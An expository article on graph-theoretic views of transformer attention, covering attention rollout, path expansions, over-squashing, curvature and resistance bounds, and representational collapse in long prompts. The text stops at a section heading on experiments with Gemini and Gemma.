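# Graph-theoretic analysis of attention in large language models

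## How does a language model's attention form a graph?

Graph-theoretic analysis of attention treats large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, as networks through which information travels. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (units of text, often words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 in which a mechanism called attention lets each token gather information from other tokens. Attention assigns a number to every pair of tokens. These numbers define a weighted graph, in which the tokens are nodes and the numbers are the strengths of the edges between them. Researchers can then ask the same questions about a prompt that they would ask about a road map or an electrical circuit, such as how many routes lead from one word to the answer and where those routes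 narrow.

### Inside a transformer

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, such as GPT. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts one by one. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, which serves as the token's starting state. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then updates the states of all the tokens in parallel.

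Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only place where tokens exchange information. It runs as several heads side by side. A head multiplies each token's state by three learned matrices and so produces three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token $i$ should take from token $j$, the head computes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key (multiply the entries pairwise, add up the results) and passes all such scores through a function named softmax:

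$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of token $i$ add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The sum stops at $m = i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Implementations add minus infinity to the scores of all later tokens before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Without the mask, a model would have access during training to the token it is supposed to predict.

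The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, and a fourth learned matrix (the output matrix) maps the sum back to the full length of a state. The weights therefore determine which tokens information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what that information is. The layer adds the results of all its heads to the token's old state, a step called the residual connection. The layer's second part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens, and its result is added to the state in the same way. This network holds two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Normalisation steps rescale the states along the way.

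After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final state by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This step doesn't use the other tokens' final states, so a word in the prompt can affect the next token only if information about it has reached the last token's final state. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole analysis on this fact.

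### From weights to a graph

Arrange the weights of one head in a matrix, with a row for each token that reads and a column for each token that it reads from. The mask puts zeros above the diagonal, and the softmax makes every row sum to 1. For three tokens that spread their attention evenly, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

To get a directed graph, draw an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ wherever $a_{ij}$ is above zero, and label it with the weight. The arrows point the way the information goes, from earlier to later tokens. (Some papers draw them the other way round, from the reader to what it reads.)

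The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the vectors whose direction it doesn't change. For a triangular matrix, they are the diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of $A$ are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In a causal attention matrix, the diagonal entries are the weights that each token gives itself. The first is always 1, because the first token can attend only to itself. The others are below 1, because softmax gives every earlier token some weight. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) plots the eigenvalue sizes of several early heads in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and finds that the heads are often strongly contractive, meaning that the tokens keep little weight on themselves. The eigenvalues don't show where the rest of the weight goes. They are all near 0 except the first if every token attends to its predecessor,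 and also if every token attends to token 1. Yet the first pattern passes different information to each token, while the second passes the same information to all of them.

One matrix covers one layer. To represent the whole model, *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses a layered graph in which node $(\ell, i)$ stands for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 for the starting states. An edge runs from $(\ell-1, j)$ to $(\ell, i)$ whenever $j \le i$. Every edge goes to the next layer, including those for a token's attention to itself, so the graph has no cycles. With three tokens and two layers, the graph has nine nodes and twelve edges.

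Each head has its own matrix, so the usual approach is to average the matrices of a layer's heads. This keeps each row summing to 1 but blurs differences between heads. If one of sixteen heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other fifteen give it 0, the averaged edge has a weight of only about 0.06.

### Rollout: multiplying the layers

The top layer's attention weights alone don't measure how much each input token contributes, because the states have already mixed by then. When the last token attends to position 2 in layer 20, it reads a state that already holds material from tokens 1 and 2, in proportions that depend on the nineteen layers below. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They treat each weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge, multiply the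 weights along each route between two nodes, and add up the products.

Matrix multiplication does precisely this. For two layers,

$$(A^{(2)}A^{(1)})_{ij} = \sum_k a^{(2)}_{ik}\, a^{(1)}_{kj}$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one path from input token $j$ to position $k$ after the first layer, then to position $i$ after the second. Each additional layer adds another factor to the product and another intermediate position to sum over. The first layer's factor is rightmost in the product because it acts on the states first.

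If both layers use the matrix $A$ from above, one route to the last token is 1 → 2 → 3, which starts at input token 1, passes through position 2 and ends at position 3.

| Input token | Routes to the last token and their weights | Rollout weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 1 → 3: 6/18; 1 → 2 → 3: 3/18; 1 → 3 → 3: 2/18 | 11/18 |
| 2 | 2 → 2 → 3: 3/18; 2 → 3 → 3: 2/18 | 5/18 |
| 3 | 3 → 3 → 3: 2/18 | 2/18 |

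In each layer, the last token gives one third of its attention to each of the three tokens. Across the two layers combined, the first token receives 61 per cent of the weight, although no head gives it more weight than any other token it attends to. The first token has three routes to the last position, while the third token has one. With $L$ layers, as Jin and colleagues note, the number of routes from token $s$ to token $t$ is $\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$. In a 28-layer model, the last position can be reached by 28 routes from the token just before it and by about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back.

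The same numbers can also be read as probabilities. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, treats the product as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the present position. The walk starts at the last token's final state and moves down one layer at a time, choosing the next position with probability equal to the attention weight. It reaches input token 1 with probability 11/18. The last row of the rollout matrix is thus a probability distribution over the prompt's tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, take this row as their central object because the model makes its prediction from the last token's final state.

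The example leaves out the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema include it by replacing each matrix $A$ with $\frac{1}{2}I + \frac{1}{2}A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that half of every token's weight stays on that token. The one half is a convention, and Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimate the proportions for each layer from the model.

The plain product of attention matrices is exactly right for a network with one head per layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward networks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write out this model in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. The final state of token $i$ is a weighted sum of the input tokens' starting states, each multiplied by the same product of value matrices. The weights are the rollout entries. Language models in use are more complicated, and for them rollout is an approximation.

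### Transformers as graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and updates each node's state using the states of its neighbours. In *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, Joshi (2025) compares the equations of graph neural networks and transformers and finds the same three steps in both.

| Step | Graph neural network | Transformer layer |
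|---|---|---|
| Message | A function of the states of nodes $i$ and $j$ | Token $j$'s value vector times $a_{ij}$ |
| Aggregation | Sum, mean or maximum over the neighbours of $i$ | Sum over all the tokens that $i$ may read |
| Update | A small network combines the result with $i$'s old state | Residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward network |

Graph attention networks, one family of graph neural networks, even compute their messages with a softmax over learned scores. Transformers still differ from graph neural networks mostly in the graph itself. A molecule's bonds, for example, are given in advance and stay the same in every layer. A transformer starts from a graph that connects every token to every other, although in a decoder the causal mask deletes the edges from later to earlier tokens. It then computes new edge weights for each head, layer and prompt. Lee (2025) calls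 this "soft topology" in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks*. The survey by Arroyo and colleagues likewise treats the attention matrix as a learned adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes of a graph connect.

They also argue that the two designs should share their weaknesses, including over-squashing, a loss of sensitivity to distant inputs that graph neural network researchers have studied since 2021. The equations do match, but whether the weaknesses carry over is an empirical question, because the graphs are so different. Information in a molecule may have to cross many bonds, or pass through a single bond between two dense clusters. In a decoder with an ordinary causal mask, every earlier token has a direct edge to the last token in every layer. Any over-squashing there must come from how small the weights are and how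 much information has to fit into one state. Models with a sliding-window mask, where a token reads only its nearest neighbours, have graphs more like a molecule's. With a window of 101 tokens, information from the first token of a 1,001-token text needs at least ten layers to reach the last.

### Expanding the model into paths

Elhage and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, reached a similar sum over routes without starting from graph theory. They studied small transformers that have attention layers but no feed-forward networks. Because of the residual connection, a layer takes the states $x$ to $x + H(x)$, where $H$ stands for what its heads contribute. For two layers with one head each, and with the attention weights held fixed, the model multiplies out like a school algebra exercise:

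$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1) = I + H_1 + H_2 + H_2H_1$$

Every term is an end-to-end path. The first bypasses both heads, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through both. Elhage and colleagues call the last term a "virtual attention head" because it behaves like a head in its own right, with the attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, which is also the rollout product. But each term also has a matrix, built from the value and output matrices along the path, that specifies what the path does to the information it moves. Rollout omits this matrix, so it doesn't distinguish between two paths with equal attention weights, even if one copies a word faithfully and the other nearly erases it.

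The expansion requires the attention weights to be held fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a thought experiment with two runs, recording all the attention weights in the first and forcing the model to use them in the second. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, which is why the expansion works. In an ordinary run the logits are not linear in the tokens, because changing a token also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights.

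One of the two-layer models studied by Elhage and colleagues shows how much this matters. Terms that pass through two heads contributed little to its predictions. The important link between the layers was that a first-layer head changes what a second-layer head attends to. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. At the second "Marie", a second-layer head, which Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, attends to "Curie" and makes that word the likely continuation. It can find "Curie" because a first-layer head has already written into the state of "Curie" which word came before it. The rollout product contains a strong route from the first "Marie" through "Curie" to the end of the text, so rollout would rightly give the first "Marie" some credit. But the first "Marie" matters because it helps to set an attention weight, and a description that takes the weights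 as given can't represent that effect.

### Graph scores and measured influence

Graph scores and influence are easy to confuse. A graph score, such as rollout, is an estimate computed from the attention graph alone. Influence is an effect measured by changing a token or taking a gradient. Abnar and Zuidema measured it by "blank-out", replacing each token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Jin and colleagues swapped a token for another of its class, such as one unused letter for another, and recorded the change in the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when a token's starting state shifts by a tiny amount.

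An edge with a large attention weight can carry almost no information. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads with nothing relevant to attend to often attend to a default token, whose small value vector adds little to the output. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) present rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information. They do not interpret its scores as causal effects because rollout omits the value and output matrices, the normalisation and the feed-forward networks.

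Graph scores are attractive because they take little computation. A forward pass, which is one ordinary run of the model on a prompt, already computes every attention weight, so rollout adds only some matrix multiplications. Jin and colleagues scored every token of a prompt with a path-based method in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. Measuring influence by replacement takes another forward pass for each token, or about 250 passes for a 250-token prompt, and computing a gradient takes a backward pass. The graph is also easy to update as the model writes, because each new token adds one row to every attention matrix and the causal mask keeps the earlier rows from changing.

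One pass is also enough to build a richer graph, such as the one in *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which includes edges for the feed-forward networks and the residual connections. Ferrando and Voita start at the final state and work downwards, keeping an edge only if the vector it contributes is close enough to the sum it feeds into. This took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 sentences, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that intervenes on the model's internal states. All of these methods need access to the model's internal states or weights, so someone who sees only the text it produces cannot build the graph.

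## What is over-squashing, and why might it happen between tokens?

In a graph neural network, one layer gives each node information about its neighbours, two layers give it information about its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. A node can respond to something ten edges away only if the network has at least ten layers. But with each added layer, the number of nodes within reach tends to multiply, while the length of each node's state, which summarises them, stays the same. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) called the resulting loss of information over-squashing.

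Older language models had a milder version of this problem. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and kept everything they had read in a single vector, so the amount of information that vector had to hold grew in proportion to the length of the text. In a branching graph, the amount grows exponentially with distance.

### Packing a tree into one vector

Alon and Yahav tested the idea with an artificial task on binary trees. Each leaf has a letter and a number, the root has only a number, and the network must output the letter of the leaf whose number matches the root's. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from tree to tree, so information about all the leaves has to travel to the root. They measured accuracy on the training examples, because a network that can't fit even those has a problem more basic than poor generalisation. Graph convolutional networks, which take roughly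 an average over a node's neighbours, reached only 70 per cent on trees of depth 4, which have 16 leaves. At depth 5, none of the networks they tested fitted the data perfectly.

How long would the state have to be? A tree of depth $r$ has $2^r$ leaves, and there are $(2^r)!/2^{2^r-1}$ distinguishable ways to place the letters on them (swapping the two branches below a node makes no difference). A vector of $d$ numbers with 32 bits each can take $2^{32d}$ values. To answer every case correctly, the network needs

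$$2^{32d} > \frac{(2^r)!}{2^{2^r-1}}$$

For depth 8, this gives a minimum of 45 numbers. Yet even with 512 numbers per state, trained networks fitted no tree deeper than 7. Storage space alone can't explain this failure. Training also has to find a way to pack the leaves into the vector, which it may fail to do.

Alon and Yahav then looked for the same bottleneck in networks that other researchers had already tuned. On QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, they changed only the last layer, connecting every atom in a molecule to every other atom. The error fell by 42 per cent on average across six types of network, while doubling the length of the states reduced it by only 5.5 per cent. Most of these networks already had enough layers to span a molecule, so longer reach doesn't explain the gain. But connecting all the atoms in every layer raised the error by 1,500 per cent, because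 it discarded the information about which atoms share a bond.

### Sensitivity as a measure

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proposed a way to measure the effect. They take the derivative of node $i$'s state after $r$ layers, $h_i^{(r)}$, with respect to the starting state $x_s$ of a node $s$ that lies $r$ edges away. A derivative near zero means that changing $s$ hardly changes $i$. They show that

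$$\left|\frac{\partial h_i^{(r)}}{\partial x_s}\right| \le (\alpha\beta)^r\,(\hat A^r)_{is}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how steeply the network's update and message functions can rise. $\hat A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix, rescaled so that a node with many edges gives each of them less weight. As with rollout, raising the matrix to a power adds up the weights of all routes with that number of edges. On a ring, where every node has two neighbours, each edge has a weight of 1/2 in the simplest version of this matrix. Two nodes on opposite sides, ten edges apart, are joined by two routes of that length, so their entry in the tenth power is $2 \times 2^{-10}$, or 1/512.

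Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended the bound to states of any length and examined how a designer could reduce over-squashing. Their bound has one factor for the network and one for the graph. Longer states increase the network's factor, but equally for all pairs of nodes and at some risk of overfitting. Adding layers doesn't generally help either. If the number of layers is close to the distance between the nodes, the bound shrinks with distance, and in much deeper networks the gradients used for training tend to vanish. Their experiments showed that the shape of the graph affects how well a network can move a label from one node to another. At the same distance, the same design could reach perfect accuracy on one graph and drop to random guessing on another.

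### Curvature, resistance and cuts

Several older quantities from geometry and graph theory describe that shape more directly.

Curvature gives a score to a single edge. On a sphere, paths that start out side by side converge, and on a saddle they spread apart. The graph version tests for the same thing by counting the triangles and four-sided loops that contain the edge. If there are none, the formula of Topping and colleagues for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ reduces to

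$$\mathrm{Ric}(i,j) = \frac{2}{d_i} + \frac{2}{d_j} - 2$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of edges at the two nodes. (If either number is 1, they set the curvature to zero.) An edge between two nodes with five edges each then scores −1.2, while each edge of a lone triangle scores 1.5. Strongly negative edges act as bridges between neighbourhoods that have little other contact. Topping and colleagues prove that such an edge comes with low average sensitivity between nodes two steps apart, but their proof covers only two layers.

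Effective resistance applies to any pair of nodes. Treat each edge as a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm and send a current of 1 ampere in at node $u$ and out at node $v$; the voltage between them is the effective resistance $R_{uv}$. Wires in a row add up, so a single path of six edges has a resistance of 6. Separate paths share the current, so two paths of 2 and 3 edges together have a resistance of $1/(1/2+1/3) = 1.2$. In matrix form,

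$$R_{uv} = (1_u - 1_v)^T L^+ (1_u - 1_v)$$

where $1_u$ is a vector with a 1 at node $u$ and zeros elsewhere, and $L^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the graph's Laplacian (the diagonal matrix of the nodes' edge counts minus the adjacency matrix). Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, compare two edges that both have a curvature of −1.2. One is the only link between two parts of its graph and has a resistance of 1. The other has a resistance of only 0.6, because current can also take detours too long for curvature to pick up. Black and colleagues prove an upper bound on sensitivity that gets lower as resistance rises. It holds for any two nodes and any number of layers, as long as the graph is undirected and not bipartite (its nodes don't split into two groups with edges only between the groups).

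Commute time is the average number of steps a random walker needs to get from $u$ to $v$ and back. It equals $2mR_{uv}$ in a graph with $m$ edges, so the commute time between the ends of the six-edge path is $2 \times 6 \times 6 = 72$ steps. Di Giovanni and colleagues show that, on average and under simplifying assumptions about the network, nodes with a long commute time between them exchange information poorly, however many layers the network has.

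The Cheeger constant $h$ measures the worst bottleneck in a whole graph. Each way of splitting the nodes into two groups gives a ratio, which is the number of edges between the groups divided by the sum of the node degrees in the group where that sum is smaller. The constant is the lowest such ratio. For two clusters of five nodes, fully connected inside and joined by a single edge, it is 1/21. Checking every split takes too long in a large graph, so researchers usually compute the spectral gap $\lambda_1$, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. It is related to $h$ by Cheeger's inequality, $h^2/2 \le \lambda_1 \le 2h$. A small gap shows that the graph has a bottleneck but doesn't identify the nodes it separates.

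### Lost sensitivity and limited capacity

Alon and Yahav were concerned with how much a vector can hold, while the later papers measure how strongly one node responds to another. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can have either problem without the other.

Mishayev and colleagues used the Ring Transfer task from earlier work, in which a single label has to travel halfway round a ring. Each node passes on only one label, so a short state is enough at any distance, but the gradients shrink drastically as the ring grows. In their new Two-Radius task, $n$ source nodes and $n$ target nodes all connect to one central node. Each source has an identifier and a label, and each target must output the label of the source with the same identifier. Two layers are enough to solve the task, but the central node has to hold all $n$ pairings at once. When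 they raised $n$ from 10 to 200, the accuracy of graph convolutional networks fell while the gradients got only slightly smaller.

| | Ring Transfer over distance $r$ | Two-Radius with $n$ pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Layers needed | $r$ | 2 |
| State length needed | Constant | Grows like $n \log n$ |
| Gradients as the task grows | Shrink drastically | Shrink slightly |
| Resistance between source and target | $r/2$ | 2 |
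| Cheeger constant | $1/r$ | 1 |
| Curvature of the edges | 0 (for $r \ge 3$) | 0 |

Resistance and the Cheeger constant reflect the growing difficulty of Ring Transfer but stay the same in the Two-Radius task as $n$ grows. Curvature doesn't reflect the difficulty of either task. With $k$ central nodes, the resistance between a source and its target falls to $2/k$. But adding central nodes doesn't help, because they all receive the same messages and compute the same state.

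The capacity argument also has a gap because, as in the tree test, a vector can in principle hold far more than networks learned to store in it. Mishayev and colleagues prove that the central node's states, counted together across all layers, need at least $\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac{n}{2}$ numbers of $b$ bits each. For 200 pairs and 32 bits, that is about 21 numbers, yet they trained networks with 256 and 1,024. They suspect that the hard part is mapping a growing collection of inputs into one state without distorting the collection.

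A small transformer solved the Two-Radius task with 100 per cent accuracy at every size. Attention let each target read its matching source without going through the central node. A decoder's last token also has a direct edge from every earlier token, which should make the capacity problem less severe than in a tree. But each Two-Radius target needed only one label, whereas a language model's last token may have to combine many facts in one state.

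### Does over-squashing matter in practice?

Graph researchers disagree about how much harm over-squashing does. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it rarely limits accuracy on real tasks. They think the information a node needs usually lies within a few edges of it, and that bottlenecks often separate groups of nodes whose information is of little use to each other. Where distant nodes matter, Kormann et al. expect that a network can usually process them in separate portions instead of holding everything at once.

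To support this, they tested three methods of rewiring, which means adding or removing edges before the network runs. Two use curvature to choose the edges, and the third alternates between the original graph and a sparse but well-connected one. They compared these with unmodified networks on eleven datasets, at depths of 2 to 64 layers, and tuned the settings each time. On Cora, a standard dataset for classifying nodes, the unmodified network reached 77.1 per cent accuracy at its best depth, and the rewired ones reached between 75.4 and 77.7. On Enzymes, a protein dataset, all three methods lowered the best accuracy. On Proteins, all three raised it, from 66.5 per cent to between 68.1 and 72.9. These mixed results fit their conclusion that rewiring brings no consistent gain.

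We can conclude less from their experiments about over-squashing in general. Curvature is the only measure of over-squashing they apply to the graphs, and under Topping and colleagues' definition, the curvature is zero for both tasks in the table above. The gain on QM9 is also evidence against the view that fixing bottlenecks doesn't help, particularly because the original networks came from a search over 500 configurations. Black and colleagues found that adding edges to lower the total resistance outperformed one of the curvature methods that Kormann and colleagues later tested. *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026), which appeared nine months after the position paper, still credits resistance-based rewiring with significant improvements over networks without it.

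Part of the disagreement arises because researchers define over-squashing inconsistently, a point on which Kormann and colleagues agree with a 2025 position paper by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica. Adding edges can restore lost sensitivity without increasing limited capacity, as the extra central nodes did in the Two-Radius task. The choice of task also matters, because losing distant information does no harm if labels depend only on nearby nodes. It can do harm in language, where the answer to a question about a contract may depend on one clause many pages back.

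### A bound for tokens

Not all of these tools work on a causal attention graph. A random walker that can move only from earlier to later tokens can never return, so commute time has no meaning there. Lee points out that the resistance bound of Black and colleagues also excludes causal graphs. Resistance has directed versions, and *Effective Resistance Rewiring* (2026) uses one. Sensitivity needs no adaptation, because a derivative makes sense whichever way the edges point. Barbero and colleagues therefore use it in their theorem, which bounds the sensitivity of the last token's final state to each input token.

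Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. With one head per layer, and with each normalisation step treated as division by a constant, a layer computes

$$z_i = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \frac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_{j\le i} a^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,x_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad x_i^{(\ell)} = z_i + \psi(z_i/\beta_2)$$

where $\psi$ is the feed-forward network. Now hold the attention weights fixed and ask how much $z_i$ changes when $x_j^{(\ell-1)}$ does. Attention contributes $a^{(\ell)}_{ij}/\beta_1$, and if $i$ and $j$ are the same token, the residual connection adds 1. Call the total $\bar a^{(\ell)}_{ij}$. The feed-forward step then multiplies any change by at most $1 + \sigma/\beta_2$, where $\sigma$ is the steepest slope of $\psi$.

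A change to input token $s$ can reach the last token $t$ through any sequence of positions, one after each layer. The chain rule says to multiply the factors along each sequence and add up the products. Collecting the constants in $C$, and writing $y_t$ for the last token's final state after a last normalisation by $\beta_3$, gives

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s^{(0)}}\right\| \le C \sum_{s\le k_1\le\cdots\le k_{L-1}\le t} \bar a^{(L)}_{t\,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar a^{(2)}_{k_2k_1}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{k_1s}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\beta_3}\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{\beta_2}\right)^{L}$$

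(The formula printed in the paper has one summation index too many. A route through $L$ layers has only $L-1$ positions to choose, since both of its ends are fixed.)

The sum is an entry of the matrix product $(I + A^{(L)}/\beta_1)\cdots(I + A^{(1)}/\beta_1)$. If $\beta_1 = 1$, the product equals $2^L$ times Abnar and Zuidema's rollout with half of each token's weight on the residual connection. Rollout, which they proposed as a rule of thumb, is then proportional to an upper bound on sensitivity in this simplified model.

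Holding the attention weights fixed is the more serious of the theorem's two simplifications. In a real model the weights change with the tokens, which adds terms to the derivative that the bound leaves out, so the true sensitivity can exceed the stated limit. The induction head that finds "Curie" after a second "Marie" depends on its weights changing in this way. The other simplification treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, though in practice it depends on the state and varies from token to token. Barbero and colleagues say that both assumptions could be dropped, but that the formula would become much more complicated. They also leave out the value matrices, whose sizes would enter the bound as further factors.

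### Counting the routes

Barbero and colleagues observe that early tokens have many more routes to the last position than late ones. The formula that Jin and colleagues give for the number of routes follows from a short argument. A route from token $s$ to token $t$ moves forward by $t-s$ positions in all and can spread these steps over the $L$ layers in any way, including no steps in some layers. Write each step as a star and put a bar between one layer and the next. This gives a row of $t-s$ stars and $L-1$ bars, and every arrangement of the row is a different route. Choosing which places hold the bars gives

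$$\binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

For three tokens and two layers, this gives the 3, 2 and 1 routes listed earlier. Information from the second-to-last token has to move only one position, which can happen in any layer, so it has as many routes as the model has layers. The last token has a single route to its own final state, straight up through the layers.

It is tempting to conclude that the first tokens of a prompt must dominate the output. But each route carries a weight, and when a token's attention is spread over more tokens, the individual weights shrink. The three-token example with even attention shows how far the count can mislead. Adding the residual connection, with $\beta_1 = 1$, changes no route but increases the weight of every edge from a token to itself:

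| Input token | Routes | Share of total weight, no residual connection | Share with residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 61% | 32% |
| 2 | 2 | 28% | 24% |
| 3 | 1 | 11% | 44% |

The last token has the fewest routes, and it goes from the smallest share to the largest.

Even the weighted sum is only an upper bound on sensitivity. Adding terms raises the bound but doesn't show that the actual sensitivity is close to it. If one token's bound is 10 and another's is 2, their actual sensitivities could be 1 and 2. Contributions from different routes can also cancel. Two routes that change the output by +0.5 and −0.5 add 1 to the bound but have no net effect on the output.

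A small upper bound would be more informative, since it would prove that a token has little effect, at least with the attention weights held fixed. But the constants make a small bound hard to obtain. If $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\sigma$ are all 1, the bounds for all the tokens in a prompt sum to $4^L/\beta_3$, and for 28 layers $4^L$ is about $7 \times 10^{16}$. In their analysis of infinitely deep models, Barbero and colleagues set $\beta_3$ to $4^L$ so that the two cancel.

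They use the theorem to partly explain why models often recall the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle. Early tokens have more routes by which their information can survive. They attribute the better recall of the latest tokens to a preference for recent text that models learn in training. In the three-token example, the same U-shaped pattern appears without training because the residual connection keeps so much of the last token's own state.

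## Can information be lost before it reaches the last token?

Barbero and colleagues also studied when two different prompts leave the last token in almost the same final state, which they call representational collapse. The prediction depends only on that state, so if the two states are equal after rounding, the model must answer both prompts the same way. They prove that collapse occurs for one kind of pair, a long prompt and the same prompt with its last token repeated.

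### One more copy of the last token

The proof starts from the softmax. If every attention score lies between $-B$ and $B$, then in a prompt of $n$ tokens no weight that the last token gives can exceed

$$\frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

so the largest possible share of any one token shrinks as the prompt grows.

Adding a second copy of the last token leaves the states of all earlier tokens unchanged because of the causal mask, so we only need to compare the old last token with the new one. Both start in the same state, which the residual connection carries upwards in both prompts. (If the prompts ended in different tokens, the residual connection could keep their final states different, which is why the theorem requires a repeated token.) Any difference must therefore come from attention. If the extra copy receives a weight $w$, the head's output moves a fraction $w$ of the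 way towards that token's value vector, and $w$ is at most $e^{2B}/(n+1)$. The next layer starts from two nearly equal states, and the same argument applies to it and every layer above.

In a small example, a head spreads its attention evenly over a start token with value 0 and $k$ ones with value 1. Its output is $k/(k+1)$, and adding another 1 increases it by $1/((k+1)(k+2))$. The last column shows the outputs rounded to bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models that keeps eight significant binary digits.

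| Number of ones | Output | Output with one more | Difference | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.9167 | 0.0076 | 0.9102 and 0.9180 |
| 18 | 0.9474 | 0.9500 | 0.0026 | 0.9492 for both |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9902 | 0.0001 | 0.9883 for both |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.000001 | 1 for both |

This head starts to confuse neighbouring counts at 18 ones. A real state has thousands of entries, and some may do better. A head that recorded the start token's share, $1/(k+1)$, would keep neighbouring counts apart for longer, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero. The theorem guarantees collapse at some length but doesn't give that length for any particular model. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in a coarser format to save time, should make collapse happen sooner.

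The argument so far ignores positions. The attention formula doesn't account for word order, so models add positional information to the scores, most often with RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position. The extra copy moves the last token one place further from everything it attends to, which changes all the scores. The theorem assumes that the effect of position shrinks to zero with distance. Under this assumption, only the scores of nearby tokens change noticeably, and in a long prompt those tokens have little of the total weight.

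Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that RoPE does not always fade like this, and they rely on experiments for that case. They also give an example where the argument fails. If the scores are 1, 0, 1, 0 in one prompt and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, repeating at longer lengths, the two sets of weights differ by a total of about 0.92 (out of a possible 2) at every length. A different way of encoding positions might therefore prevent collapse.

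### Attention spreads out in long prompts

The limit on attention weights also matters when no tokens are repeated. Suppose one token has the answer to a question, and its score is 5 points above those of all the other tokens. It gets 60 per cent of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens, 13 per cent among 1,000 and 0.15 per cent among 100,000. Researchers call this decline softmax dispersion. To keep its share, the token would need a lead that grows with the logarithm of the prompt length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax with bounded scores must disperse as prompts grow, whereas functions that can set small weights to exactly zero need not. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failure to find the right document in very large collections to dispersion, and tests a correction that multiplies the scores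 by a factor proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is the size of the collection.

A token's influence doesn't necessarily fade away. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the study of collapse beyond the repeated last token, notes that changing the first token in a decoder also changes the states of the next few tokens, because they have little else to attend to. The change can therefore reach the end through those tokens as well.

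Counting is also difficult because a weighted average doesn't preserve the number of items that went into it. Barbero and colleagues prove that without a causal mask or positional information, a transformer gives the strings 10 and 1100 identical states, since the proportions of 1s and 0s are the same. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a similar reason, the state after repeated copies of a token converges to the state of that token alone as the number of copies grows. A model can still detect the length of a run from positional information or from the shrinking share of attention left for other tokens.

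### Experiments with Gemini and Gemma

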